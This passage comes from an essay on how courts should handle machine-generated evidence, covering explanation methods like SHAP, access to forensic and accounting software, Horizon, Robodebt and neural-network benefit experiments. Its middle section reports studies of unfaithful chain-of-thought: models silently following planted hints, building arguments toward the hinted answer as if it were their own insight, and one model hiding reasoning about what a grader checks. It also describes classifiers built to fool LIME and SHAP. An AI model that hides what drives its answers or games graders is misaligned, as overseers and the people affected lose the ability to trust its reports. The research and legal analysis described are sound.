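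The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a separate input. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both rated large patches of the image, but two methods that rated single pixels showed almost no agreement.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as they did for the fraud score, but a court must still choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed people who work with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either applied a personal rule of thumb, such as favouring one method, or said they did not know. An expert who presents a SHAP chart should therefore expect to be asked why she did not use LIME, and saying that she always uses SHAP is a poor answer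 under Rule 702.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only SHAP's way of dividing up a score meets three conditions: the contributions must add up to the score, a missing fact must get nothing, and a fact's contribution must not fall if the network changes so that the fact matters more. She might cite this proof to argue that SHAP is the only correct method, but it does not determine which reference claimant to use, and that choice can decide a case.

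If the welfare office compares the woman with somebody who also gets cash wages but has not moved, the reference score becomes 0.40. The move then accounts for the entire difference of 0.50, and the cash wages account for none of it, because both people have them. If cash wages are common mainly among recent immigrants, the office has an obvious motive to prefer this comparison, and its arithmetic would still be correct.

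### Explanations from the other side

Bordt and colleagues base their whole argument on motives like this one. They call a setting cooperative when, for example, a developer looking for faults in her own system wants the most revealing explanation she can get. In an adversarial setting, such as a dispute over a refused loan, the bank wants an explanation that the customer cannot use against it. Litigation is also adversarial, almost by definition.

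In their view, a complicated network has no single true reason for an output, so the bank can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. It picks the method, the settings and the reference group. It can also pick the model, because several models may be equally accurate and still yield different explanations. In one of their experiments, two models agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.

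In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained a model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly assigned labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything.

A dishonest party can go further and build a model that misleads the explanation methods. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided by race alone yet received innocent-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP. This result also shows that Bordt and colleagues slightly overstate their point. A complicated network may have no unique reason for an output, but some explanations are still false, and a court would want to know if it had been given one.

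They advise an outside examiner to ignore the supplied explanation and test the system directly. To check whether an explanation relates to the system at all, she must be able to run the system on inputs she chooses. With that access, she can look for discrimination herself, using people and comparisons that the bank did not select.

A court could still use explanations but limit the bank's control over them. It could fix the method, the settings and the reference group before either side sees a result, or let the customer's expert produce her own explanation. That would stop the bank from picking whichever explanation suits it. It would not help if the bank had chosen its model with explanations in mind, and the judge would still need a basis for choosing one method over another. Bordt and colleagues say that nobody has a principled basis for that choice.

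### When a language model writes out its reasons

Large language models offer another kind of explanation, because they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike the steps in a symbolic system's trace, which they often resemble, these written steps do not limit what the answer can depend on. In the time-limit example, step 3 could use only the date that step 2 produced, so a different date at step 2 could change the answer. A language model computes each word from everything before it, including the original documents, so its answer can depend directly on something in those documents that is missing from the written steps.

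Suppose the welfare office gives a language model the woman's file and asks whether her claim is fraudulent. A caseworker has written "probably a fraud" on the first page. The model writes four careful paragraphs about her bank statements and concludes that the claim is fraudulent. The reader cannot tell from the text whether the reasoning in those paragraphs led to the conclusion, or whether the caseworker's note did and the paragraphs merely justify it.

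Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Because they planted the hint, they know at least one thing a faithful explanation would have to include.

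Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known study of this kind in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a court should not take length as a sign of candour.

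Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The worst model acknowledged the hints about 40% of the time and the best 90%. When the hint was that the user favoured a particular answer, the average was 54%. The caseworker's scribble is roughly this type of hint. These figures are approximate because deciding whether a text "acknowledges" a hint takes judgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

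Many of these models produce a long working text before a shorter answer for the user. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87% of the working texts but only 29% of the answers. In disclosure, a party who receives only the answer should therefore ask for the working text too.

Later in 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe found in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a problem needs more computation than the model can do before it produces the next word. The model then has to use its own text as scratch paper, so the text becomes part of what causes the answer.

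They tested this on eleven models with two kinds of hint, both pointing to a wrong answer. The simple hint gave the answer in a label near the question. The complex hint gave a calculation the model had to carry out to find the answer. All eleven models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. This hidden use, after subtracting the wrong answers the models would have given anyway, ranged from 3% of questions for two models to 38% for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always said so.

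This helps a court check a long calculation, although a symbolic solver would provide a trace that is faithful by design. It does not help much with the influences that lawyers worry about most. A caseworker's opinion or a foreign-sounding name can sway an answer without any calculation, so the model can produce the answer without writing that influence down.

The condition also depends on the model. Most of the models needed to write out the steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without writing anything. A vendor who shows that one model must write out its reasoning would have to show it again for the next model. However, Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually mentioned the harder hints even when they could have worked them out without writing. They think this is a habit from training and warn that different training could remove it.

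They also followed one model, OLMo-3, through its training. After an early stage, it often worked out the right answer, wrote that the hint contradicted it, and said that it was giving in. After the next stage it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to build an argument that led to the hinted answer and present this as its own insight. The later behaviour is much more dangerous in court, because the text reads like an honest opinion.

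Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful. A lawyer can use the same test on a model that says signature A is older than signature B by asking in a fresh session whether B is older than A. If it answers yes to that too, at least one of its arguments is wrong, however fluent both are.

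A model can also mention an influence and then write that it is setting it aside. Suppose the model reading the woman's file writes that the caseworker's remark is not evidence and should be disregarded, and then finds the claim fraudulent anyway.

A search for undisclosed influences would not flag the remark, because the written reasoning mentions it. But the text cannot show whether the model really dismissed it. The remark may have determined the answer, or the model might have reached the same finding without seeing it. The same doubt would arise if a model wrote that it was disregarding a defendant's previous conviction and then found against him. In a symbolic system the question has a definite answer, because a rule that did not apply cannot have affected the result.

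### Looking inside the network

If the text is unreliable, an expert might examine the computation. The owner of a network can record every number it computes to produce an output, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

Researchers first tried to find out what single units respond to. In one image network, a group of units became active wherever there was a face. But one unit often helps represent several unrelated things, as Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) explain in *Explainable AI techniques*. Researchers therefore train a second network to break the first network's activity into a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. They then label each pattern according to the inputs that activate it. When Anthropic did this for an early Claude model, the patterns captured about 65% of the model's behaviour. If an expert testified that no pattern for "race"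 was active, the opposing lawyer could object that race might have played a part in the 35% the patterns did not capture.

A simpler tool is the probe, a small program that learns to detect one thing from a network's internal numbers. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes could predict whether a model would use a planted hint before the model wrote any reasoning. These early predictions were as good as those of a language model that read the complete reasoning afterwards, and probes applied at the end did better. At least for planted hints, then, the internal numbers can contain information about an answer's cause that the text leaves out.

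Other tools turn a model's internal numbers into words. Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in the system card, the report it published with the model in April 2026. The blog post *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* quotes readouts about what an automatic grader was likely to check, but the model's written reasoning mentioned none of this. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) produce a readout for each word or part of a word that a model writes, then train a classifier on the readouts to find where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

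Anthropic has begun to use readouts to judge individual outputs. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, an investigator used these tools to examine transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a score of 6 or more means the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice the model made. The judge scored 43% of the transcripts that high for one such state, treating the situation as a test. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this state changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

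A court would have the same complaint. If a readout connects the caseworker's scribble to the finding of fraud, the claimant still has to show that the finding would have been different without the scribble. The simplest test is to delete the scribble and run the model again. If an expert can't remove the influence from the input, they could suppress the corresponding pattern inside the model and see whether the answer changes. This is better evidence of cause than a readout alone, provided that suppressing the pattern does not also disrupt something else.

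Judges could ask for a probe's error rate, as they could for the voice-comparison network. To measure it, a laboratory could plant a caseworker's remark in thousands of files and count how often the probe correctly reports whether the remark changed the answer. This works only because the laboratory knows which remarks it planted. Real influences, such as a slight distrust of people with a certain accent, may look quite different inside the network, so the measured error rate might not apply to them.

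### An explanation as a lead

The best reply to these objections is that an explanation can be useful even if it is wrong. It can suggest what to test, and the test can provide the evidence, much as a detective follows up an anonymous tip without treating it as proof.

*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a forensic tool improved in this way. The tool sorts records of computer traffic into normal activity and various types of attack. Its classifier combines many decision trees and is not a neural network, but SHAP works the same way on both. For real cases, the tool uses a frozen model, checks that nobody has altered it, and stores a SHAP explanation with each prediction.

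An early version scored 0.984 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, which was suspiciously good given how little information it had. SHAP ranked the time of each event as the most important input. Vela and Pellicer then realised that the dataset's creators had recorded each type of attack in a separate session, so the time revealed the type of attack. Without the time as an input, the score fell to 0.662.

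This example shows a weakness in relying on measured accuracy alone. The test records came from the same sessions as the training records, so more testing on that data would only have confirmed the high score. The researchers also did not need to trust SHAP's explanation, because they could test it by removing the time feature. If SHAP had been wrong about that feature, removing it would have made little difference to the score, and they would have lost only a few hours of work.

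Explanations were less decisive in a later failure. Vela and Pellicer ran the tool on ordinary traffic from their own computer, and it classified all 111 events as attacks. They credit SHAP with revealing three causes. One was an input that counted events without adjusting for the length of the recording, which SHAP can help show. Another was that the training program had ignored the types of attack and trained the model only to separate normal traffic from everything else. A chart of contributions is unlikely to have shown that by itself, so somebody must also have examined the training process. After the corrections, the tool classified about 87% of the events as normal. The trial on traffic they knew to be harmless exposed the failure, and SHAP helped them find part of the reason.

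They also treat agreement between SHAP and expert knowledge as a sign that an explanation is sound, but they judge that agreement too generously. In a port scan, an attacker tries many entry points, called ports, on other computers, yet in their main example of a detected scan, the number of different ports counted against calling it a scan. They still describe the overall pattern as consistent with scanning. A defence lawyer should ask what pattern they would have considered inconsistent.

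An explanation that points to bias is thus more useful than one that does not. If SHAP lists race among the reasons for a fraud score, the claimant's expert can change the recorded race in a few hundred claims and count how many scores change. If SHAP does not list race, she should run the same test anyway, because SHAP would also have omitted race for the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built. Either way, she needs to run the network herself.

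## The case for putting access to the system first

The woman with the high fraud score can run these tests only if the welfare office lets her expert use its neural network. If the office refuses, a symbolic system would not help her either, because she would never see its trace. Some legal scholars, including the law professors Andrea Roth and Rebecca Wexler, therefore care less about the kind of program than about whether the other side can inspect, run and test it.

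Roth rejects a broad rule excluding risky machines, modelled on the rule against hearsay. The hearsay rule is designed for people who could take an oath and answer questions in court, which no machine can do. Courts also turned to machines largely because human witnesses make so many mistakes. A judge who excludes a DNA program's result may leave the jury with an eyewitness who saw the attacker for three seconds. Roth would rather admit the result and give the defence the means to challenge it.

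### What the other side should get

American trials rely mostly on cross-examination to expose bad evidence, but eyewitness identifications are a partial exception. An honest witness can be certain and wrong because the police showed her photographs in a suggestive way. Questioning her in court seldom reveals this, so judges may have to examine the procedure before the jury hears from her. Software also makes mistakes without lying, and it tends to repeat them from case to case. Roth therefore wants most of the checking to happen before trial. The party relying on a program would have to give the other side:

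- the program itself, so that an expert can run it with different inputs;
- the training and any other software that she needs to use it;
- an account of the program's assumptions, with its earlier outputs and its source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) where she needs them to understand those assumptions.

The list includes training because defendants have reported that some courses, such as those on a program that extracts data from phones, are open only to the police. A system's earlier outputs can matter as much as its code. If a breath tester gave several other drivers implausible readings on the same evening, a defence expert has a specific reason to doubt the defendant's reading.

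Roth also cites a proposal by Jennifer Mnookin, another law professor, that courts should admit a computer simulation only if the opponent can change its key inputs. If a crash simulation sets the driver's speed at 60 miles an hour, his lawyer could enter 50 and see whether the cars still collide.

A defendant has only a few months and usually little money to examine these programs, so Roth wants people outside the case to be able to study them too. Some academics have been unable to get research licences for commercial forensic software. Roth proposes a legal presumption that researchers and defence experts are entitled to a licence for any program the government uses to prove guilt.

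Outsiders can learn a lot even without the code. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a news organisation, used public records to compare COMPAS scores with later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants dangerous much more often than white ones. The company replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true. Suppose that, in each of two groups, 70% of the people labelled high risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low risk do:

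| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 600 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 800 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 400 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend but labelled high risk | 240 (60%) | 60 (9%) |

The label means the same in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is seven times as likely to get the bad label. Roth concludes that lawmakers must decide what they mean by fairness before anyone tests a program for it. Without the journalists' access, nobody outside the company could have used figures to raise the question of what fairness means, though the access did not settle it.

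She also wants independent experts to stress-test software before courts rely on it, for instance by giving it extreme or malformed inputs. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist who often works for the defence, complained in 2018 that nobody financially independent of STRmix's makers had tested it. To protect trade secrets, a trusted body could test the software confidentially, as drug regulators do with products that companies hope to patent. This would be much better than no outside testing, but defendants would have to trust the testers. The same problem led NIST's scientists to turn down private access to laboratories' DNA data.

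### Why developers want secrecy

A company may spend years on a program that a competitor could copy in minutes. Some developers add that the code would not help a defendant much. The makers of TrueAllele let defence experts run it for a limited time, under restrictions and without the source code. Mark Perlin, its developer, estimated in a New Jersey case that the program had about 170,000 lines of code and that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years.

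Developers can also point to the Alcotest, which had 19,500 reported errors, only nine of which seemed able to affect a reading. A lawyer who told a jury only the total would make the machine look far worse than it is.

Wexler responds to the commercial argument in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). Trade-secret law protects companies against competitors, and a defendant who asks to examine DNA software is not competing with its maker. When one company sues another, judges routinely order them to disclose trade secrets under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. Wexler finds it hard to justify giving less access to someone who could go to prison. She would abolish the trade-secret privilege in criminal cases, since judges can already refuse requests for irrelevant material and use protective orders for the rest.

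One of her examples is Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record whom the parole board turned down after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form but could not show how much it had raised his score, because the company kept the weights secret. With the New Mexico points table, he could have subtracted the points himself.

Not all courts agree with Wexler. In 2015 a California appeal court let TrueAllele's makers withhold the code from Martell Chubbs, who was charged with a murder committed in 1977. The court thought he had not shown that he needed the code to test the result.

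That standard is hard to meet, because a defendant can rarely say what is wrong with code he has not seen. But a court that always ordered disclosure on request would invite requests meant only to wear down the prosecution. It would probably be better to require the defence to explain what its expert would look for, and then give the expert access to the code.

### What reviewers have found in DNA programs

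New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse DNA mixtures and used it in over 1,300 criminal cases. For years the city refused to let defence experts see the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city to show the code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*, and Adams reviewed it.

He found a function that the city had not disclosed. The program left a locus out of its calculation if the alleles detected there together made up at least 97% of those in the population. Suppose three loci give ratios of 20, 5 and 0.1, the last of which favours the suspect. Their product is 10. If the program drops the third locus, the ratio becomes 100, and the jury cannot tell from the result that evidence favouring the suspect was left out.

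Jeanna Matthews and colleagues later measured the effect in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019). The function had acted on 104 of the 439 samples from the laboratory's validation study, and it shifted results towards including people whose DNA was not in the mixture. This does not mean that the function produced 104 false matches or changed the outcome of any trial. The city defended the program but had by then replaced it with STRmix.

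The FST shows a weakness in judging a program only by its validation record. The city altered the program after a state panel had approved it and did not tell the panel, so a court that relied on the approval was relying on tests of a different version.

Running the program might have revealed the function, but an expert would have had to try a mixture containing nearly all the common alleles and notice that one locus no longer affected the result. Reading the code revealed that condition directly. Once people knew about the function, they could run samples with and without it and measure its effect. People learned different things from the two kinds of access, which is a reason to doubt the ruling in *Anderson* that the chance to run TrueAllele made its code unnecessary.

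The faults in STRmix look less alarming. Its makers have disclosed several coding errors themselves, and in 2015 the authorities in Queensland confirmed that one had affected 60 criminal cases there. According to Roth, the known errors could make the program understate a match but not overstate it. That usually helps the defendant, but it can hurt an innocent one who argues that somebody else committed the crime, because the program would understate the evidence against the real culprit.

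Both programs came up in *State v. Pickett*, the New Jersey case in which Perlin gave his estimate. Prosecutors had used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to evidence from a fatal shooting in Jersey City. They offered to let his expert inspect the code if she agreed to be liable for a million dollars for mishandling it, but the defence refused. In February 2021 an appeal court instead ordered disclosure under a protective order. It told judges to consider whether a disclosure request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they could protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

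The court held that a judge could not properly decide whether TrueAllele was reliable until independent experts had been able to examine the code. Its order also covered records of testing, reported bugs and changes to the program. Perlin had objected that reviewing the code would take eight and a half years, but these records meet much of that objection because a reviewer can use them to start with the parts that the developers changed and the problems that followed.

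*Pickett* established a right to examine TrueAllele's code without establishing that the software was faulty, and the code could turn out to be excellent. A public defender who cannot pay a software expert to review it gains little from an order granting access.

A less obvious problem with protective orders is that they can stop an expert from telling anyone else what she found. Adams's findings about the FST were partly secret at first, although prosecutors had used the same program to convict other people. In October 2017, Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's request. The code became public, which allowed Matthews and her colleagues to study it. A judge who protects a company's code should at least allow experts to report faults to other defendants.

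### A face search behind an arrest

In *State v. Arteaga*, most of the useful undisclosed information was outside the code. After an armed robbery at a New Jersey shop in 2019, state investigators searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent video to the New York police, whose analyst took a still from it, ran another search and reported Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him out of sets of photographs.

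As in *People v. Reyes*, prosecutors did not plan to use the search as evidence, but in June 2023 an appeal court ordered them to give the defence details of the program and its error rates, the photograph the analyst searched with, any edits to it, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The court thought this information could be relevant to whether the witnesses had identified the right man.

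The list of candidates could be the most valuable item. If Arteaga was thirtieth and a man with a record of similar robberies was second, Arteaga's lawyer could ask why the police never investigated the other man. The two searches also need explaining, because they may have used different programs, photograph collections or stills, and any of these could explain why only one search found Arteaga.

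The photograph matters too, because analysts do not always search with the suspect's face. Clare Garvie's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) describes a 2017 case in which New York detectives had a poor image of a man stealing beer. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson and arrested somebody from the results. A one-line record of the search would have revealed this to a defence expert, who would not have found it by studying the network's weights.

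### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

If readable rules were enough to protect people, the worst failures of machine evidence should have involved programs that nobody can read. Horizon was ordinary accounting software. Fujitsu, a technology company, built it for the British Post Office, whose branches were mostly run by self-employed subpostmasters. Its central rule was one that any shopkeeper would recognise:

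expected cash = cash at the start + cash received − cash paid out

When subpostmasters counted less cash than the Horizon accounting system showed, the Post Office usually treated the difference as their debt and often prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

The rule was right, but software faults sometimes gave it wrong figures. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000. The screen failed to close, so she pressed Enter three more times, and Horizon recorded another delivery each time. The four recorded deliveries came to £32,000, so her branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

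A log showing four identical deliveries in quick succession would have made this fault easy to suspect. Fujitsu kept detailed transaction records, but in many prosecutions the Post Office did not obtain them or did not give them to the defence. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that Horizon had contained numerous bugs. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A subpostmaster on trial could not explain such changes to a jury without knowing about them.

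Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. In May 2024 Parliament took the extraordinary step of quashing hundreds more by statute.

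Many reformers blame a legal presumption. English courts presume that computers, like mechanical instruments, were working properly unless there is evidence that they were not. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that Parliament reversed this presumption in 1984. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, a party relying on a computer had to show that it had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the output. On the Law Commission's advice, Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the old presumption returned.

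The presumption makes some sense for a wristwatch, which usually shows when it has stopped, but Horizon could process thousands of sales correctly and still duplicate one delivery. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, says that computer scientists have no accepted presumption that all software is reliable.

It is less clear how many convictions the presumption caused. Green thinks the cases might have gone differently under section 69. But GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* reports that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Section 69 was also weaker than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills because she was familiar with how they worked. A court might well have accepted a brief assurance from a Fujitsu employee in the same way.

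The government blames the Post Office's deliberate failure to examine and disclose evidence. DIGIT reports the government's view that a new presumption could not stop a party from misleading the court. That is true, but the presumption and the failure to disclose were more closely connected than this view implies. Under the presumption, a subpostmaster had to produce some evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that Horizon worked. The Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records containing that evidence, so the less they disclosed, the harder the presumption was to challenge.

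Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Ministers worry that if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and computer worked, fraud and sexual-offence trials could take much longer. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded, wanted prosecutors and software developers to bear the burden of proving reliability.

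Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69 in February 2026. A revised amendment in March would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence in three situations: if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied it was reliable. The revised version is better designed than section 69 because a prosecutor would not have to prove that a phone works when everyone accepts that its text messages are genuine.

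James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords that other countries already demand more. According to a letter he had from the minister, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He also had the impression, according to Parallel Parliament, that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases, instead of passing a statute. The sponsor withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law without it in April 2026.

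Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system", as Parallel Parliament reports. Neither version of the amendment fully solved this problem. Moving the burden of proof would force the prosecution to produce evidence, but a defendant would still need the logs to test it.

The rules had also changed little by the summer. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, with a proposal to encourage compliance with conditions that were already law. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the part on hearsay. A change to the rules can make prosecutors explain computer evidence earlier, but the presumption is still in place.

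The Court of Appeal has received the first case about Capture, the faulty accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. In July 2026, Sir Wyn Williams wrote that the last five volumes of the public inquiry's report were still some months away (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026).

### Robodebt's correct arithmetic

Westminster Brief reports that in the Lords debate, a peer who had helped investigate technology in the justice system recalled a witness's warning about "high-volume data that is mostly about poor people". Australia's Robodebt scheme used such data. From 2015 to 2019 it compared people's tax records with the welfare benefits they had received, and demanded money back from those it calculated had been overpaid.

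Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, then lost her job and spent the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. The tax office knew her income for the year but not when she had earned it, so Robodebt spread it evenly. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. The trace would be:

1. *Fact:* she earned A$26,000 in the year. *Rule:* divide by 26 fortnights. *Result:* she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.
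2. *Rule:* reduce the benefit by half of any earnings above A$100. *Result:* the reduction is A$450, so she should have received A$50 a fortnight.
3. *Fact:* she received A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. *Result:* she owes 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

She owes nothing, because the law based her entitlement on what she earned in each fortnight, and she had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed benefit. The program applied its formula correctly, so testing for coding errors would not have found a mistake. The formula would have been right for somebody who earned the same amount all year, but people who move on and off benefits often have the most variable earnings.

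The false premise is in the first line of the trace, where anyone who knows the law could find it. The people who got the demands often did not see it set out so plainly. The early letters did not properly explain the averaging. Some asked people to confirm their annual income, and somebody who truthfully confirmed A$26,000 supplied the figure that created her debt. To dispute the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier. As with Horizon, an official system had produced a number and the individual had to disprove it.

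A few people did have their debts reviewed by someone who could assess the calculation critically. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He did not have to measure the program's error rate or hire a software engineer, because the premise was wrong in law. The same objection therefore applied to every debt that depended on it. If a neural network had estimated the fortnightly earnings, he might have seen only that its estimate was wrong for one claimant.

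This is an advantage of readable rules, but it did little for anyone else at the time. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed against Carney's ruling nor stopped averaging. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. A judge later said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

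A trace helps only if it exists, reaches the person affected and is read by somebody able to challenge its premises. The records that might have cleared the subpostmasters often stayed with Fujitsu. Carney had the calculation and the legal knowledge to reject it, but the demands continued for another two and a half years.

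## Experiments on how errors in a system are found

Terry Carney found Robodebt's mistake by reading a calculation, and Nathaniel Adams found the FST's undisclosed function by reading code. Investigators worked out what Clever Hans was doing by testing him. These examples cannot show which method works best, because they leave out the errors that nobody found. Researchers can compare methods better in an experiment where they write the correct rules themselves, train a system on cases decided by those rules, and see which ways of examining the system reveal what it has failed to learn. Researchers in AI and law have run such experiments since 1993.

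### A made-up benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

1. The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
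4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The last condition would be odd as policy. Bench-Capon included it because distance has opposite effects for the two kinds of patient, and legal rules often make the effect of one fact depend on another in this way.

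The conditions use 12 facts about each claimant, since each contribution year counts separately. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant facts to see whether they would mislead a neural network. He generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. He split the ineligible cases equally among the six conditions, made each one fail its assigned condition, and chose its other facts at random. He then trained three networks, with one, two and three layers of units between the inputs and the output. On 2,000 new cases of the same kind, the networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, respectively.

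Bench-Capon next invented claimants who met every condition except possibly the one on age. He varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women, which took only 42 cases. Two of the networks approved practically everyone, including small children. The third took some account of age, but it approved people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. A similar test showed that all three networks ignored the condition on distance.

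### How a network can score 99% with two conditions missing

Suppose a network has learned four of the conditions and treats the other two as always satisfied. Among 1,200 ineligible cases, it correctly rejects the 800 that Bench-Capon made fail one of those four. The other 400 fail on age or distance, but their remaining facts are random. If each of the four known conditions has an even chance of failing, the number of these cases that satisfy all four is

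400 × (½)⁴ = 25

The network wrongly approves those 25 and gets everything else right, so it scores just over 98.95% on 2,400 cases. It rejects most people who are too young because they are also ineligible for another reason, such as having too much capital or not being married to the patient.

Bench-Capon calculated this figure rather than measuring it, but he checked the idea with ineligible cases that each failed only one condition. The networks' scores fell to between 72% and 77%. If half of the cases in this test were eligible, as in his training data, a network that had fully learned four conditions would have scored 83%, so the networks had probably learned some of those four imperfectly.

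He suggests that real claims might be more like the ones in this harder test, because people seldom apply for a benefit they have no hope of getting. Disputes that reach a tribunal are probably narrower still, because the two sides are likely to agree on most of the conditions and argue about one. A vendor could truthfully report 99% accuracy for a network that gets more than a quarter of such claims wrong.

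### Test sets for a single condition

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. They used training sets of 2,400 and 50,000 cases to check whether the original networks had too little data, and they ran everything 50 times.

Steging and colleagues also built dedicated test sets, each for one condition. In the set for age, all 40,000 claimants satisfy the other five conditions, so the right answer depends only on age and sex. A network can do well on this set only if it has learned the age condition. The set for distance works the same way. They compare this method to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time.

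They trained some networks on data like Bench-Capon's first set, where an ineligible claimant usually fails several conditions, and others on data where each ineligible claimant fails exactly one. These are the average scores for networks with one hidden layer, as percentages:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Test with single failures | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, several failures | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
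| 2,400 cases, single failures | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 cases, several failures | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 cases, single failures | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Half the claimants in the distance set qualify, so approving everybody would score 50%, and the first network did no better. In the age set 42.5% qualify, so rejecting everybody would score 57.5%, more than the first network's 52.1%.

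With twenty times as much training data, the score on the ordinary test rose to 99.8%, but performance on the two hard conditions, age and distance, improved only a little. Steging and colleagues drew their random facts from ranges in which a claimant meets the other four conditions only about 1.4% of the time, so a network could ignore age and distance and still score almost 99.8% on the ordinary test. A longer test of the same kind would have measured that score more precisely but would not have exposed the problem.

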